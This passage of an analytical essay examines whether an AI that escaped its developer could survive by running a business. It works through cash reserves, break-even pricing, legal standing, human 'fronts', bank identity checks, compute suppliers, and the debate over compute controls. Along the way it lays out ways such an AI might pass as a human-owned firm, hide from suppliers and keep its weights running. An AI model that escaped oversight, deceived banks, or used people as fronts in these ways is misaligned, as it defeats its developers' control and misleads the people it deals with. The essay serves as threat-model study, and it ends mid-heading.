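| $20,000 | $1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 35% | 45% |
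| $10,000 | $0 | 56% | Certain |
| $10,000 | −$1,000 | 77% | Certain |

(Volatility is $5,000 a month in every row.)

The formula assumes that each month's result is independent of the last, that results follow a bell curve whose average and spread never change, and that the trader never borrows and leaves all its profits in the business. In practice, bad months tend to cluster, for example in a recession, which makes ruin more likely than the formula implies. Credit, or an owner with savings, makes ruin less likely. If the owner withdraws everything above $10,000, the business will eventually run out of cash, however profitable it is.

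Even so, the formula reproduces much of what researchers have found about young firms. For the trader with $10,000 and a gain of $1,000, the risk of running out of money is 3% in the first month, rises to between 7% and 8% in the second, and then falls. It is 35% over the first year and about 9% over the second. The trader learns nothing and earns nobody's trust in that time, so the risk falls only because most of the survivors have more money.

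The formula also gives a reason for the liability of smallness. If a firm has twice the cash and twice as many customers, and the customers' payments vary independently, then K, m and s² all double. The chance of ruin falls from 45% to 20%, just as it did when the cash alone doubled. The larger firm is no better run, but it is safer because one bad customer matters less to it.

### What an AI actor pays for

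An AI actor would not need to pay itself a wage, so its outgoings could be very low. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of about a dollar an hour for running one cheap model under certain configurations. That is $24 a day, compared with $374 for the median firm in 2015. With that firm's typical balance of $12,100, the actor could run continuously for more than 500 days. This is a favourable case, because the hourly figure excludes tools and failed work, and Qu and colleagues also note that some agent software uses enough computing power to make it expensive to run.

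An AI actor has to buy compute to think at all. A baker with an empty bank account can still plan how to find customers, because planning costs her nothing. An AI actor spends some of its reserves whenever it looks for work, reads a reply or decides to turn down a bad job, even if no sale follows.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice. They set up six AI agents to keep themselves running on the open internet, and charged the cost of each model call against a budget. At first the software woke the first agent, sami, every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget overnight on waking up and going back to sleep. The agents had a fixed starting balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance,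 for a book of sami's essays. It was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own initiative.

The experiment is a better test of whether agents can find paying work than of whether they can do it. Masumori and colleagues blame partly the agents, which were much better at solving a problem someone gave them than at finding one worth solving, and partly the online sign-up checks that keep software out. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since come out. The agents also spent much of their time on music, essays and conversation, which a system focused on making money might not do. Still, their m in the formula was clearly negative, so a larger starting balance would only have delayed running out of cash.

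### What it can fall back on

When Chase surveyed about 500 small business owners in January 2026, 61% said their revenue or expenses had been fairly unpredictable over the past six months. 30% said they had responded by using personal funds, and 27% by taking on more debt. The bank balances in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's data therefore understate what a firm can draw on. About three-quarters of owners put their own money into the business at the start, according to US Small Business Administration figures that the institute cites.

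An open actor's trading balance is all the money it has. It has no credit history, and no collateral that a lender could lawfully seize and sell, since even valuable weights would be stolen property. Lenders would also know that they would struggle to collect an unpaid debt from it, and would refuse to lend. Nor would it get the weeks of credit that suppliers usually give established customers. It can't file for bankruptcy, which gives a company in trouble time to negotiate while a court holds off its creditors. A fronted actor could avoid much of this because its company can borrow and go bankrupt like any other, although a new company with no trading record would often need a person to guarantee the loan.

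An AI actor might or might not share the joiner's problem of waiting for payment. Cryptocurrency payments can arrive within minutes, so an actor that sold small jobs for immediate payment would not need reserves to cover a wait. But customers are reluctant to pay an unknown seller before they have seen the work.

### The price of a finished task

Whether m is positive depends on the price of a finished task and the cost of producing one. AI agents fail at some of what they attempt, and they pay for the computing either way. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, provide the basic calculation. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get one success. The price p of a task must therefore satisfy

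p ≥ C / R

If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 40% of the time, the actor must charge at least $50 to break even. At a 10% success rate, it must charge at least $200. The break-even price is the same if the customer allows only one attempt and pays only for good work, because the actor then earns 0.4 × p on average for each $20 it spends. C should include everything the actor spends per attempt, including a share of server rent and of the cost of finding the customer.

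Erol and colleagues used test questions with known answers, so failures were obvious and the only cost was computing. In trade, the actor may not know that its work is bad until a customer complains, so it must either pay for checking, which raises C, or accept refunds and lost customers.

The break-even price and the ruin formula together show how small an actor's margin for error may be. Suppose an actor with $600 attempts 100 jobs a month, once each, at a cost of $20 per attempt. It is paid a price p immediately for each of the 40% that succeed. Its average monthly gain is 100 × (0.4p − 20), and its volatility is p × √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9p.

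| Price per job | Average monthly gain | Ever runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $400 | 0.4% |
| $52 | $80 | 23% |
| $49 | −$40 | Certain, after 15 months on average |
| $45 | −$200 | Certain, after 3 months on average |

If the price falls from $60 to $49, a drop of less than a fifth, a very safe business becomes one that is bound to fail. The percentages are optimistic because they are based on a steady 100 jobs a month and no run of failures with a common cause. If customers paid after 30 days, the actor would spend about $67 a day while waiting, and its $600 would last nine days.

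### Cheaper models and cheaper rivals

Erol and colleagues found that the cost of getting a correct answer from a model roughly halved every few months for difficult mathematical problems between May 2024 and February 2025. If an actor's costs fall and its prices don't, its margin grows. Even if competition forces it to pass the whole saving on to customers, it is less likely to run out of cash, because its reserve covers more attempts. Suppose costs and prices both halve, so that the job that sold for $52 now sells for $26 and an attempt costs $10. The monthly gain falls to $40, but the volatility also halves and the same $600 covers twice as many attempts, so the chance of ruin falls from 23% to 5%.

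Competition can also push the price below the actor's break-even point. A rival whose attempts also cost $20 but succeed half the time breaks even at $40, so it can profit at $45, while the actor in the table loses $200 a month at that price. An actor with its own weights pays no developer's markup, which lowers C, but its success rate may fall behind its rivals' as its model ages.

The actor also competes with its own customers, who may be able to do the work themselves. Erol and colleagues define a "frontier" cost for each problem, the lowest expected cost of a correct answer from any available model or from a human expert. A well-informed customer has little reason to pay much more than that. This is a serious problem for an actor with a rented model, because the customer can usually rent the same model at the same price. The actor's margin then has to come from skill in using the model,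 from needs the customer hadn't noticed, or from jobs that reputable sellers refuse.

Work that any model can do is likely to pay very little. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post. They expect agents that copy themselves cheaply to push down human freelancers' pay for standardized digital work. The same pressure would lower the agents' own income. If one copy of an AI actor found a profitable line of work, the other copies could find it just as easily, and they would bid against one another unless they agreed to share the market.

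Copies could pool their cash. If ten copies each had the 45% chance of ruin in the earlier example, and their luck was independent, the chance that the pool ever ran out would be about 0.03%. Few human founders could make such an arrangement with nine others they trusted completely. But copies of one model selling the same service would tend to have good and bad months together, which would make pooling less useful. If their results were perfectly correlated, the chance of ruin would still be 45%.

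Premise 3 holds in part for cash. An open actor that starts with little money has weaker support than almost any human founder, since it has no savings outside the business, no lender and no bankruptcy court. But "at least as strongly" is wrong for spending, because the actor's could be a small fraction of a firm's. If it escaped with a typical small firm's bank balance, it might outlast the firm by a year or more with no income. Over a longer period, its survival would depend on whether it could sell its work for more than C/R, which is harder because every other seller has cheap AI labour too.

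## Legitimacy: being accepted by customers, banks and the law

A seller whose work is good and cheap still needs customers willing to deal with it and, in most trades, a bank willing to hold its money. Organizational sociologists treat this as a question of legitimacy and distinguish two kinds. An organization has *cognitive legitimacy* when people understand what kind of thing it is and take it for granted. It has *sociopolitical legitimacy* when people approve of it because it follows the law and accepted standards. Haveman and David divide sociopolitical legitimacy further, into compliance with laws and regulations and the good opinion of experts.

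An organization can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, as two examples in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) show. When Prohibition began in 1920, every American knew what a brewery was, but brewing ordinary beer had become illegal. The first car makers' trade was legal, but investors were wary of it, and suppliers and customers had to learn what a car company was. An open AI actor would have little of either kind. A fronted actor would appear to have both until someone investigated the front.

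### Whether acceptance keeps organizations alive

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, asked why young voluntary social service organizations in Toronto died more often than old ones. They considered two possible reasons, that members had not yet learned to work together and that outsiders did not yet accept the organization. Three signs of outside acceptance were each associated with significantly lower death rates: a listing in a community directory, a charitable registration number and a larger board at founding. Most changes inside the organizations were unrelated to death rates. The exception was a change of chief executive, which lowered them.

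Premise 2 of the argument leaves out causes inside the firm, but the Toronto result suggests that this omission may matter less than it seemed to. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) still cites the Toronto study, three decades later, as evidence that legitimacy affects survival.

This evidence has limits. Canadian donors can generally claim tax relief only on gifts to registered bodies, so some of the benefit of registration may come from extra money rather than respect. An organization that is already failing may also never apply. And acceptance probably matters less to a seller whose customers can check the goods, as someone who buys a translation can, than to a charity whose donors and officials rarely see its work.

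Other research suggests that the effect extends beyond charities. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of local newspapers in which political turmoil affected how many papers opened and closed, but not their circulation. Customers, competitors and suppliers had more influence on circulation than on closures. If that pattern is general, an organization can sell well and still die because of political events. *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) describes how a lack of approval might harm a new venture at the start, because backers often move on to other opportunities when it fails to secure a permit or a patent.

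An open AI actor could perhaps get the equivalent of a directory listing, such as a profile on an online marketplace that admits software. It could not register with the authorities, and it would have no board.

### Why the first of a kind are at greater risk

A new bakery needs to persuade people that it is good, but the first firm of a new kind must also persuade them that such a firm makes sense. Hannan, later with Carroll, turned this idea into a theory of *density dependence*, in which an organization's risk of dying depends on how many others of its kind exist (the density).

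Two forces pull in opposite directions. Each additional organization makes the kind more familiar, but by less each time: the tenth car maker did more to make car makers seem normal than the three-hundredth. Competition grows faster and faster, because it depends on the number of pairs that could be rivals. Ten firms make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The death rate should therefore fall while the kind is rare and rise once it is crowded. One way to write this U shape is

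h(N) = h₀ × exp(−aN + bN²)

where N is the number of organizations, h₀ is the death rate when there are hardly any, a is the strength of growing familiarity and b the strength of competition. Suppose that h₀ is 30% a year, a is 0.006 and b is 0.00001. The first hundred organizations bring the rate down to 18%. The next two hundred bring it down only to 12%, its lowest point, and by the time there are six hundred it is back at 30%. (These numbers are invented to show the shape.)

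The theory has done well in tests on labour unions, breweries and many other populations. Singh and Lumsden, reviewing the early tests, called the evidence strong but listed exceptions. In studies of early American telephone companies, for instance, the effects of competition appeared as the number of companies grew, but the earlier benefit did not. Carroll attributes most of the exceptions to data that begin too late, after the kind of organisation has become familiar. Singh and Lumsden thought this explained only some of the failures.

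The sociologist Lynne Zucker raised the more basic objection that these studies never measure legitimacy, but infer its rise from the number of organizations. In a young industry such as semiconductors, the death rate might fall simply because firms copy one another's technical skills. Carroll answers that nobody can now measure what people took for granted a century ago, so inferring it from a model is a sensible substitute. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't rule out Zucker's alternative explanation. The difference matters a great deal for AI actors, because copies of a model could share technical skills within minutes while public acceptance stayed the same.

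*Organizational form emergence* (Bogaert, Boone and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of many studies and found that, on average, a new kind of organization gained legitimacy as its numbers grew, though the effect varied widely between populations. The effect seemed stronger for organizations with tangible products and goals that people found simple. An AI actor would probably sell services online for purposes its customers could not see, so it would benefit little from either.

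Outlaws also face an obstacle of their own, because growing numbers make a kind of organization familiar only if people can see the organizations. If a thousand fronted actors ran translation agencies, people would count them as translation agencies, not as AI actors. Open actors would be visible, but each new one would also reveal that another AI had escaped, which might harden opinion against the rest. So the early decline in the death rate that the theory predicts may never happen. An open actor that survived for three years might be richer, but people would still be unfamiliar with its kind and disapprove of it.

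### What the law lets an AI do

Most dealings between businesses depend on both sides being legal persons, which can own things, make binding promises, sue and be sued. People and companies are legal persons, but no major legal system treats an AI as one.

An AI that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency balance controls the money, but a court would not regard it as the owner, so the AI could not sue to get the money back if someone took it.

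Contracts are less clear-cut, because software already makes them routinely. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract without any person reviewing it. The contract then binds the people or companies that use the programs. An AI actor has no such user, so a customer who bought from it would be relying on a promise that no court could enforce against the seller.

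Customers and suppliers trust a firm partly because they can take it to court. Nobody can sue an AI actor, so it lacks this source of trust, although it also can't be bankrupted by a judgment. Singh and Lumsden suggest that researchers could date an organization's birth and death by when it gains and loses status as a legal entity, because a legal entity is liable and can take on obligations. An open AI actor would never have that status, so by this test it would not count as having been born.

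Customers pay less to a seller they don't trust. In the earlier pricing example, an actor was very safe if it charged $60 a job and certain to fail if it charged $49. Suppose customers would pay an ordinary firm $60 but, because they could not sue this actor, expected to lose an average of $12 a job to hidden faults or misuse of their data. They would offer it $48, which is too little for it to survive.

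Banks are stricter than customers. In most countries they must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who own or control it. An AI that was open about what it was would fail this check every time, however long it had traded. An AI that passed itself off as a person would risk exposure at each check. If that risk were 5% and the AI faced twenty checks in a year, it would have only a 36% chance of passing them all. Ruef argues that each step in founding a business is dangerous because it can expose a weakness, and opening an account would be such a step for this AI. Sellers of computing power also run checks.

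Legislators have so far moved to confirm that AI systems have no legal standing. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's public bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Such measures change little for an AI that acts openly, since it already has no standing, but they would matter more to one that tried to get standing through a company.

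### Companies with no people in them

Whether an AI could own property and make contracts under existing law is disputed. Starting in 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that it could, through a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose founders are unusually free to set its rules. A founder could commit the company to act as a program decides and then withdraw. The company would have no members but would still be a legal person, and the program would in effect own property and make contracts through it.

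The obvious objection is that LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has no members for some months. Bayern answered that the founders' agreement can override this rule in some states. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that legislators wrote these statutes for associations of people, and that courts would not read them as indirectly giving software legal personality. Much of the disagreement is over how literally a judge would read the statutes.

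The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki went further than Bayern. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, quotes him as saying that an algorithm controlling a company could exercise the company's rights, including the rights to privacy, to own property, to make contracts and to have a lawyer. LoPucki also doubted that any government could stop this. American states compete to register companies, and a company can easily move from one state to another. According to Davis, Delaware gets around a quarter of its annual budget from incorporation fees, so it has a motive to keep its rules accommodating.

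Davis is less fatalistic, and thinks governments could require companies to disclose their owners and directors and keep out any who aren't human. LoPucki's point about competition is an objection to one state trying this alone, but a weaker one to a national law, or to a bank that asks every company the same questions wherever it is registered.

This dispute has a limited effect on an AI actor's chances of survival. Even if Bayern is right, a person has to set the company up, so a rogue AI would need at least one willing or deceived human at the start, though it would not depend on that person afterwards. But a company without members would still have to tell its bank who controls it, and the bank would probably not accept a truthful answer. It would also be the first of its kind, and so would face the difficulties that density theory predicts for the first organizations of a new type. A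 translation agency with an ordinary human owner would attract far less attention.

### Borrowed standing

A front is therefore attractive to an AI actor, because it provides everything the law requires and lets the AI trade as a familiar type of business. Research reviewed by Haveman and David suggests that familiarity is valuable. American women of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had little formal power, but they founded new kinds of organization, which were most likely to succeed when they adopted familiar structures and practices.

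In exchange, the actor takes on the risk of relying on a human. She may quit, and the bank account depends on her signature. She may make a mistake, such as missing a tax filing, and get the company struck off. If she knows or discovers who she is working for, she may go to the police.

The front may also keep the money, since the company and everything in it legally belong to her, and the AI cannot go to court without revealing itself. Human partners protect themselves with written agreements, which were associated with a lower hazard in the survey of American founders. A rogue AI could draft such an agreement but could not enforce it. The traders in the ruin formula become steadily safer as their savings grow, but an AI that relies on a front does not, because the front has more to gain by taking the money as the amount in the company grows.

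Nobody knows how often fronts would fail an AI. If losing a front added a separate risk of 2% a month to the founders' starting hazard of 3.1%, and each loss ended the business, the share surviving a year would fall from 69% to 54%.

Using several people as fronts would make the actor less likely to lose them all but more likely to be reported. Suppose that each front has a 10% chance of quitting during a year and a 5% chance of reporting the actor, independently of the others. With four fronts, the chance that all of them quit is only 0.01%, but the chance that at least one reports the actor is 19%. Since one report could be fatal, the actor might well be worse off with more fronts.

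However, many businesses already rely on workers their managers have never met. Davis notes that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers, or about 340 drivers per employee, and that software on such platforms hires, pays and fires people. An AI actor could likewise divide routine work among many people, so that none of them could steal or reveal much. It could not spread the legal role as widely, because the bank has to identify a particular person. Drivers also have a known company behind the software, which is why they accept its orders.

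The phrase "at least as strongly" in premise 3 is right about the open actor's legitimacy problem, and if anything too weak. A human founder lacks reputation, which can be built over time, but an open actor has no legal standing at all, and trading well would not give it any. Some customers, however, may not care who sold them a cheap job if they can check it on delivery.

It is doubtful that a rogue AI trading through a human front has a special problem with legitimacy. Its customers see an ordinary new firm, so it needs no more acceptance than any other, and it may need less than a human start-up with a wholly new product. Its extra risk comes from the people it depends on, which is closer to the risk of a dishonest partner than to a lack of legitimacy. Ordinary firms face that risk too, although they can sue.

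### Whether ordinary AI agents make a rogue one normal

This could change if AI agents that work for ordinary firms and consumers became common buyers and sellers. Shopkeepers would get used to customers that are programs. The online sign-up checks that kept out the self-supporting agents in the OpenLife experiment would turn away legitimate business, so some sites would presumably relax them. According to the density argument, each new agent would make the next one seem a little more normal, and a rogue AI would also benefit from the agents that came before it.

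Haveman and David describe research on the makers of disk arrays, which are sets of disk drives that work as one. The number of makers grew, but "disk-array maker" never became an established kind of company. Most of the firms had come from other fields and still drew their main identity from them. On this view, a new kind of organization gains acceptance as more organizations become known chiefly for being of that kind.

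Ordinary AI agents look much like the disk-array makers in this respect. An airline's booking agent belongs to the airline, and a shopper's agent spends the shopper's money. If millions of these agents were at work, people would take for granted AIs that act for somebody. An AI that acts for nobody would still be strange, and it might stand out more than before. While websites test only whether a visitor is human, all programs fail alike. Once websites welcome agents as customers, the natural test is whom an agent acts for, and honest agents would always have an answer.

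A new kind of business may have to win acceptance for itself even when it closely resembles an established one. Carroll and a colleague found evidence of this among American microbreweries and brewpubs, which had to earn recognition although everyone knew what a brewery was. They eventually did, and the number of American brewers rose from 43 in 1983 to over 400 in 1995. But Carroll also compares the early days of many industries to social movements, in which committed enthusiasts argue publicly for the new industry. Escaped AIs might find a few human sympathizers, but they seem unlikely to have a trade association.

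Approval matters as well as familiarity. Lander and Heugens (2017), in *Better Together*, pooled earlier studies of density and concluded that kinds of organizations with sociopolitical legitimacy suffer less from density-related failure. Governments and experts may well come to approve of AI agents with accountable owners, but they have no reason to extend that approval to an AI that escaped from its developer.

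The spread of ordinary AI agents could make a fronted actor harder to notice. A small firm that answers its email at all hours and does the work of twenty people would once have seemed odd, but it looks normal when many honest firms run on AI. An open actor gains less, mainly at the cheap end of the market, where buyers check the result and don't ask about the seller.

To gain this acceptance, both would have to enter a crowded market. Carroll reports that organizations founded when there are already many of their kind go on to die at higher rates, and that this is perhaps the most robust finding in the theory. He suggests that they start out short of resources, or settle for marginal parts of the market and get stuck there. So an AI actor that waited until agents were common might face a higher risk of failure throughout its life.

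Businesses can also lose acceptance. American conglomerates, companies that owned many unrelated businesses, were widely accepted until the 1980s. Then evidence of their inefficiency spread, public opinion turned against them, and buyers took over many of them and broke them up. A few well-publicized thefts by rogue AIs could similarly make people wary of every agent whose owner they could not identify. Honest firms could respond by proving whom their agents work for. A rogue AI operating openly could not do this, and one operating through a front could do it only while the front cooperated.

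## Dependence on suppliers, above all of computing power

A firm's suppliers also decide whether to deal with it, and they usually give new firms worse terms than old ones. Stinchcombe saw this as part of the liability of newness, since a new organization has to rely on strangers both inside and outside it.

### Why new firms get worse terms

Much of the difference comes from *trade credit*, where a supplier delivers goods now and accepts payment weeks later. The joiner in the earlier example was $3,000 short at the start of her second month. If half of her monthly $4,000 goes on timber and the merchant waits 30 days for his money, she is only $1,000 short, and if he waits 60 days she isn't short at all. This kind of borrowing can be expensive. On a common type of invoice, the customer gets 2% off for paying within 10 days and otherwise owes the full amount within 30. A customer who can't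 pay early gives up the 2% to borrow for another 20 days, which works out at about 45% a year.

The merchant has good reasons to refuse credit to a stranger. Suppose he makes a $200 profit on a $2,000 order. If the customer never pays, he loses the $1,800 he spent on the timber, so a one-in-ten chance of nonpayment reduces his average profit to zero. A $50 credit check would take a quarter of the profit on this order, but only 2.5% of the profit on an order ten times as large. He can look at an old customer's past payments instead, and she has a reason to pay because she wants to keep buying from him.

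Personal acquaintance can partly replace a record. Uzzi's *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital* found that small American firms with social ties to their lender paid lower interest rates. The study covers bank loans, but a merchant who sells on credit also risks not being repaid.

Sellers of compute make similar distinctions. Large cloud companies commonly bill established customers at the end of the month, and they give large discounts to customers who commit for a year or more. When chips are scarce, customers with long contracts tend to get them first. A new AI actor would probably have to pay full price in advance and wait behind them.

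### What close ties are worth

Baum and Oliver (1991) followed childcare organizations in Toronto from 1971 to 1987 to see whether ties to institutions helped them survive. Organizations with such ties were significantly less likely to fail, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. The benefit also depended on the kind of organization and on how legitimate the tie seemed to outsiders. Haveman and David describe these as ties to state and community institutions, and say they can also protect an organization from the harm that change usually does.

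Institutions may prefer to deal with childcare centres that are already sound, so some of the advantage may not come from the tie. An open AI actor would lack any advantage that does come from the tie, because it has no city department or community group behind it. It would also be selling in a crowded market, and the Toronto organizations benefited most from their ties when their markets were crowded.

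Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, studied ordinary business relationships in the New York dress trade, where manufacturers design and market the dresses and contractors cut and sew them. He interviewed 43 people at 23 clothing firms, then used union records to trace which firms worked for which. Of 484 contractors, 125 failed in 1991, or about a quarter.

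The people he interviewed described two kinds of relationship. At arm's length, firms discussed little except price. In close relationships they trusted each other, shared information and worked through problems together. The union records didn't show who trusted whom, so Uzzi measured how far each contractor concentrated its work on a few manufacturers, which his interviewees regarded as a sign of a close relationship. He squared each manufacturer's share of the contractor's work and added the results:

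concentration = P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²

A contractor that did 40%, 50% and 10% of its work for three manufacturers would score 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01, or 0.42. One with ten equal customers would score 0.10, and one with a single customer 1. After adjusting for age, size, location and other differences, the predicted chance of failing within the year was 27% for contractors that spread their work most widely and 14% for those that concentrated it most.

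The interviews suggest how closeness could have this effect. One manufacturer that was moving all its production to Asia gave its close contractors nine months' notice and told the others nothing. Other manufacturers sent work to a close contractor that needed it to survive, although another shop would have given them a discount.

Still, Uzzi acknowledges that the statistics alone can't rule out that manufacturers give steady work to contractors that already look likely to survive. The data also cover only one year of failures. The manufacturers were mainly the contractors' customers, though they also sent them fabric, so the study is only indirect evidence about suppliers.

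Uzzi's findings about newcomers are more directly relevant. Close relationships usually began with an introduction from a mutual friend or an earlier personal connection, and seldom with an anonymous deal. One chief executive gave equipment to people he knew who were starting their own shops, but never to strangers: "Why should I invest my money on a guy I may never see again?" A good general reputation helped less than Uzzi had expected, because firms came and went quickly and gossip about them was contradictory.

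A founder who has worked in an industry brings such connections to the new firm. This may be one reason industry experience was among the few starting advantages that made a lasting difference in Yang and Aldrich's survey. An AI actor has no former colleagues to introduce it. A fronted actor could use the connections of the person it works through, but the suppliers would trust that person, and it would lose their goodwill if she left.

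### Too much closeness

Uzzi also measured how concentrated the manufacturers' own orders were, and found that contractors failed least when their manufacturers used a mixture of close and arm's-length relationships. His coefficients imply that, compared with this group, the odds of failure were about twice as high for contractors whose manufacturers spread their orders most widely, and about three times as high for those whose manufacturers used the fewest contractors. This result is less certain than the main one because it narrowly misses significance at the 5% level in a two-tailed test.

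His explanation is that firms that trade only with one another stop hearing about new methods and customers. Obligation can also lead a firm to help its friends beyond its means, and a quarrel between friends can turn into revenge. *Social Structure and Competition* (Uzzi, 1997), a later account of the same fieldwork, adds that very close ties can leave firms exposed to outside shocks.

Copies of one AI model that traded mainly with each other might be an extreme case, because they would tend to overlook the same opportunities and make the same mistakes. If they all bought compute from the same company, they could all lose it on the same day.

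### When a supplier has power

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the sociological theory of *resource dependence* in 1978. In this theory, a supplier has power over a firm when it sells something vital to the firm and hard to replace. Flour is vital to a bakery, but many mills sell it, so no single mill has much power over the bakery. The bakery's landlord has more power, because moving the ovens would be slow and expensive.

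The theory recommends spreading purchases and sales among several partners. Uzzi points out that it therefore predicts the opposite of his finding that the most dependent contractors were the least likely to fail. Both could be right if the effect of dependence varies with the partner's goodwill. A contractor with a single customer gets early warning and help in a bad month if that customer is friendly, but only the risk if the customer is indifferent. An AI actor that buys all its compute from one large company has only the risk, because nobody there knows it or wishes it well.

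The risk from a supplier can be written as

h = c × (1 − s)

where c is the monthly chance of losing the supplier and s is the chance of replacing it in time. If c is 5% and no replacement exists, 54% of actors survive a year of this risk. If they can find a replacement four times out of five, h falls to 1% a month and 89% survive.

The chance of finding a replacement, s, depends on why the supplier was lost. If a host goes out of business, its rivals will be glad to take its customers. If a host closes an account because it has discovered a rogue AI, it may warn its rivals, which would lower s for every seller at once. Suppose half of the losses are business failures, with an 80% chance of replacement, and half are discoveries, with a 20% chance. Then h is 2.5% a month and 74% of the AIs survive the year.

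### Compute as the vital supply

An AI actor needs compute even to look for a new supplier, so its first interruption may be permanent unless it already has another supply running or a person steps in.

An actor that rents its model is most exposed when only the developer sells that model. The developer can stop the actor by closing a single account, and has a motive to do so. The developer's computers process every request the actor makes, and the leading AI companies screen requests for misuse. If the actor is a copy of that same model, it is renting from the company it escaped from. It could try switching to a rival's model, but only a handful of companies sell the most capable ones, and its working methods might not suit the replacement.

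Renting a model whose weights are public is safer for the actor, because many companies host the same files and the actor can lose one host without losing the model. But the best public models are some months behind the best private ones in ability.

A rogue AI that has its own weights needs hardware, electricity and a place to keep the machines. It can rent all of these from a server company and depend on that company, or it can own the machines and depend on a landlord, an electricity company and people who can do repairs.

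A larger model also raises the minimum an actor must spend to run it on rented servers. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 5 terabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte. A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight servers, or 64 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $3,070 a day, roughly eight times what the median small firm paid out per day in 2015. Many copies could share the servers and split the bill, and newer chips hold more. But the actor can't rent less than the minimum in a bad month, whereas an actor that rents access to a model can send fewer requests. A smaller model avoids this problem, though it may earn less.

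### How concentrated the markets are

The compute supply chain is most concentrated at the top. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips used in data centres, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have around three-fifths of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Further down, many smaller companies in many countries rent out servers with AI chips, and the chips themselves are also sold second-hand.

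An AI actor would buy computing power at the bottom of the supply chain. Nvidia has great power over the companies that buy thousands of chips from it, but it generally doesn't know who is renting a particular chip two years later. Nvidia could have power over an AI actor only if governments, or Nvidia itself, made each buyer check its own customers.

The United States requires banks to identify their customers but has no such general rule for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train certain large models, but two years later it had not made the rule final. Sanctions law forbids sales to listed people and organizations, and export controls make sellers of advanced chips consider who will use them abroad, but neither requires a seller to find out who is really behind an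 ordinary domestic customer. The European Union's AI Act regulates those who develop, supply and use AI systems, but doesn't require those who rent out computers to identify their customers. Chinese cloud companies do ask for real-name registration.

Many sellers check customers more than the law requires, because stolen cards and unpaid bills cost them money. The identity checks that AI agents were failing in early 2026 were largely these commercial ones. They vary by seller, and a company with a real director and a working bank account would normally pass them.

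### Whether buying compute is the step to stop

AI safety researchers disagree about whether governments could stop rogue AIs by controlling the sale and rental of compute. Supporters of such controls argue that buying compute is easier to police than theft. An AI might steal money from anywhere in the world, and police often fail to prevent such thefts. But spending the money on compute requires a seller, a payment and a physical machine. An AI that rents must pay every month, and each payment is another chance to notice it. Running more copies also takes more hardware, which makes the AI more conspicuous.

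Those who hold this view also argue that rogue AIs would have far less compute than the leading AI companies, so they could keep up only if the companies slowed down a great deal. They add that a world that could agree on such a slowdown could probably also agree to restrict sales to rogue AIs.

The researchers on the other side reply that the chips are already too widely scattered to control. Many are in private hands, and nobody keeps a register of where they are. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country could keep looser ones to attract business. Running a trained model also takes much less hardware and electricity in one place than training a new one, so small operations are harder to find than large training centres. Controlling rogue AIs might even be harder than slowing down AI companies, which have offices and staff.

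Much of this disagreement is about how complete the control has to be. The sceptics concede that governments could keep rogue AIs away from most of the world's compute, and that the AIs' position would worsen as sellers handled newer chips more carefully. But they claim that some human-level AIs would be hard to eliminate altogether. The supporters of control mostly want to stop such AIs from growing large enough to be dangerous. Both could be correct, in which case rogue AIs would survive in small numbers and stay small.

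For an AI that has to trade for a living, though, restrictions that keep it small can also put it out of business, because they raise the price of compute for anyone who can't use ordinary sellers. In the earlier pricing example, an attempt at a job cost $20 and the break-even price was $50. If half of that $20 is compute and its price doubles, an attempt costs $30 and the break-even price rises to $75. The actor that was very safe at $60 a job would now lose money on the average attempt, even though nobody had found it or closed its account. Imperfect controls could therefore still bankrupt many AI actors that live on their earnings, though they would do less against one that lived on stolen money.

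The sceptics have the stronger argument under the rules of 2026, because most of the controls that would make compute a good place to stop a rogue AI don't exist. The supporters' case depends on governments acting after the danger becomes clear. A well-publicized escape might lead governments to adopt new rules quickly, but chips sold before then would stay where they were.

### Which actors are more exposed than a new firm

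An open actor that rents a leading model faces a greater risk from its supplier than almost any new firm does. The company that sells the model can shut down the actor's operations within minutes, and would want to. Renting through a front hides the actor, but it still depends on that company. Human start-ups that build their products on one company's model have a similar weakness, but the company wants their business, and they can sue if it breaks the contract.

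The position is nearly the reverse for a fronted actor that holds the weights of a fairly small model. Its one essential input, computing power, is a standard product that many companies sell, and it doesn't need a supplier's trust if it can pay in advance. A café depends much more on its landlord, and a dress contractor on its manufacturers. In the formula above, the café may have a low c, but its s is also low, while this actor's s is high as long as its suppliers take it for an ordinary firm. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about this actor's suppliers, at least until someone discovers what it is.

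Holding the weights helps an open actor much less. It can buy only from companies that would knowingly sell to an escaped AI, and these are likely to be few and to charge extra for the risk. They would also be the suppliers most likely to take its money and deliver nothing, as dishonest suppliers have already done to AI agents in simulated businesses.

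## What happens when AI agents run businesses

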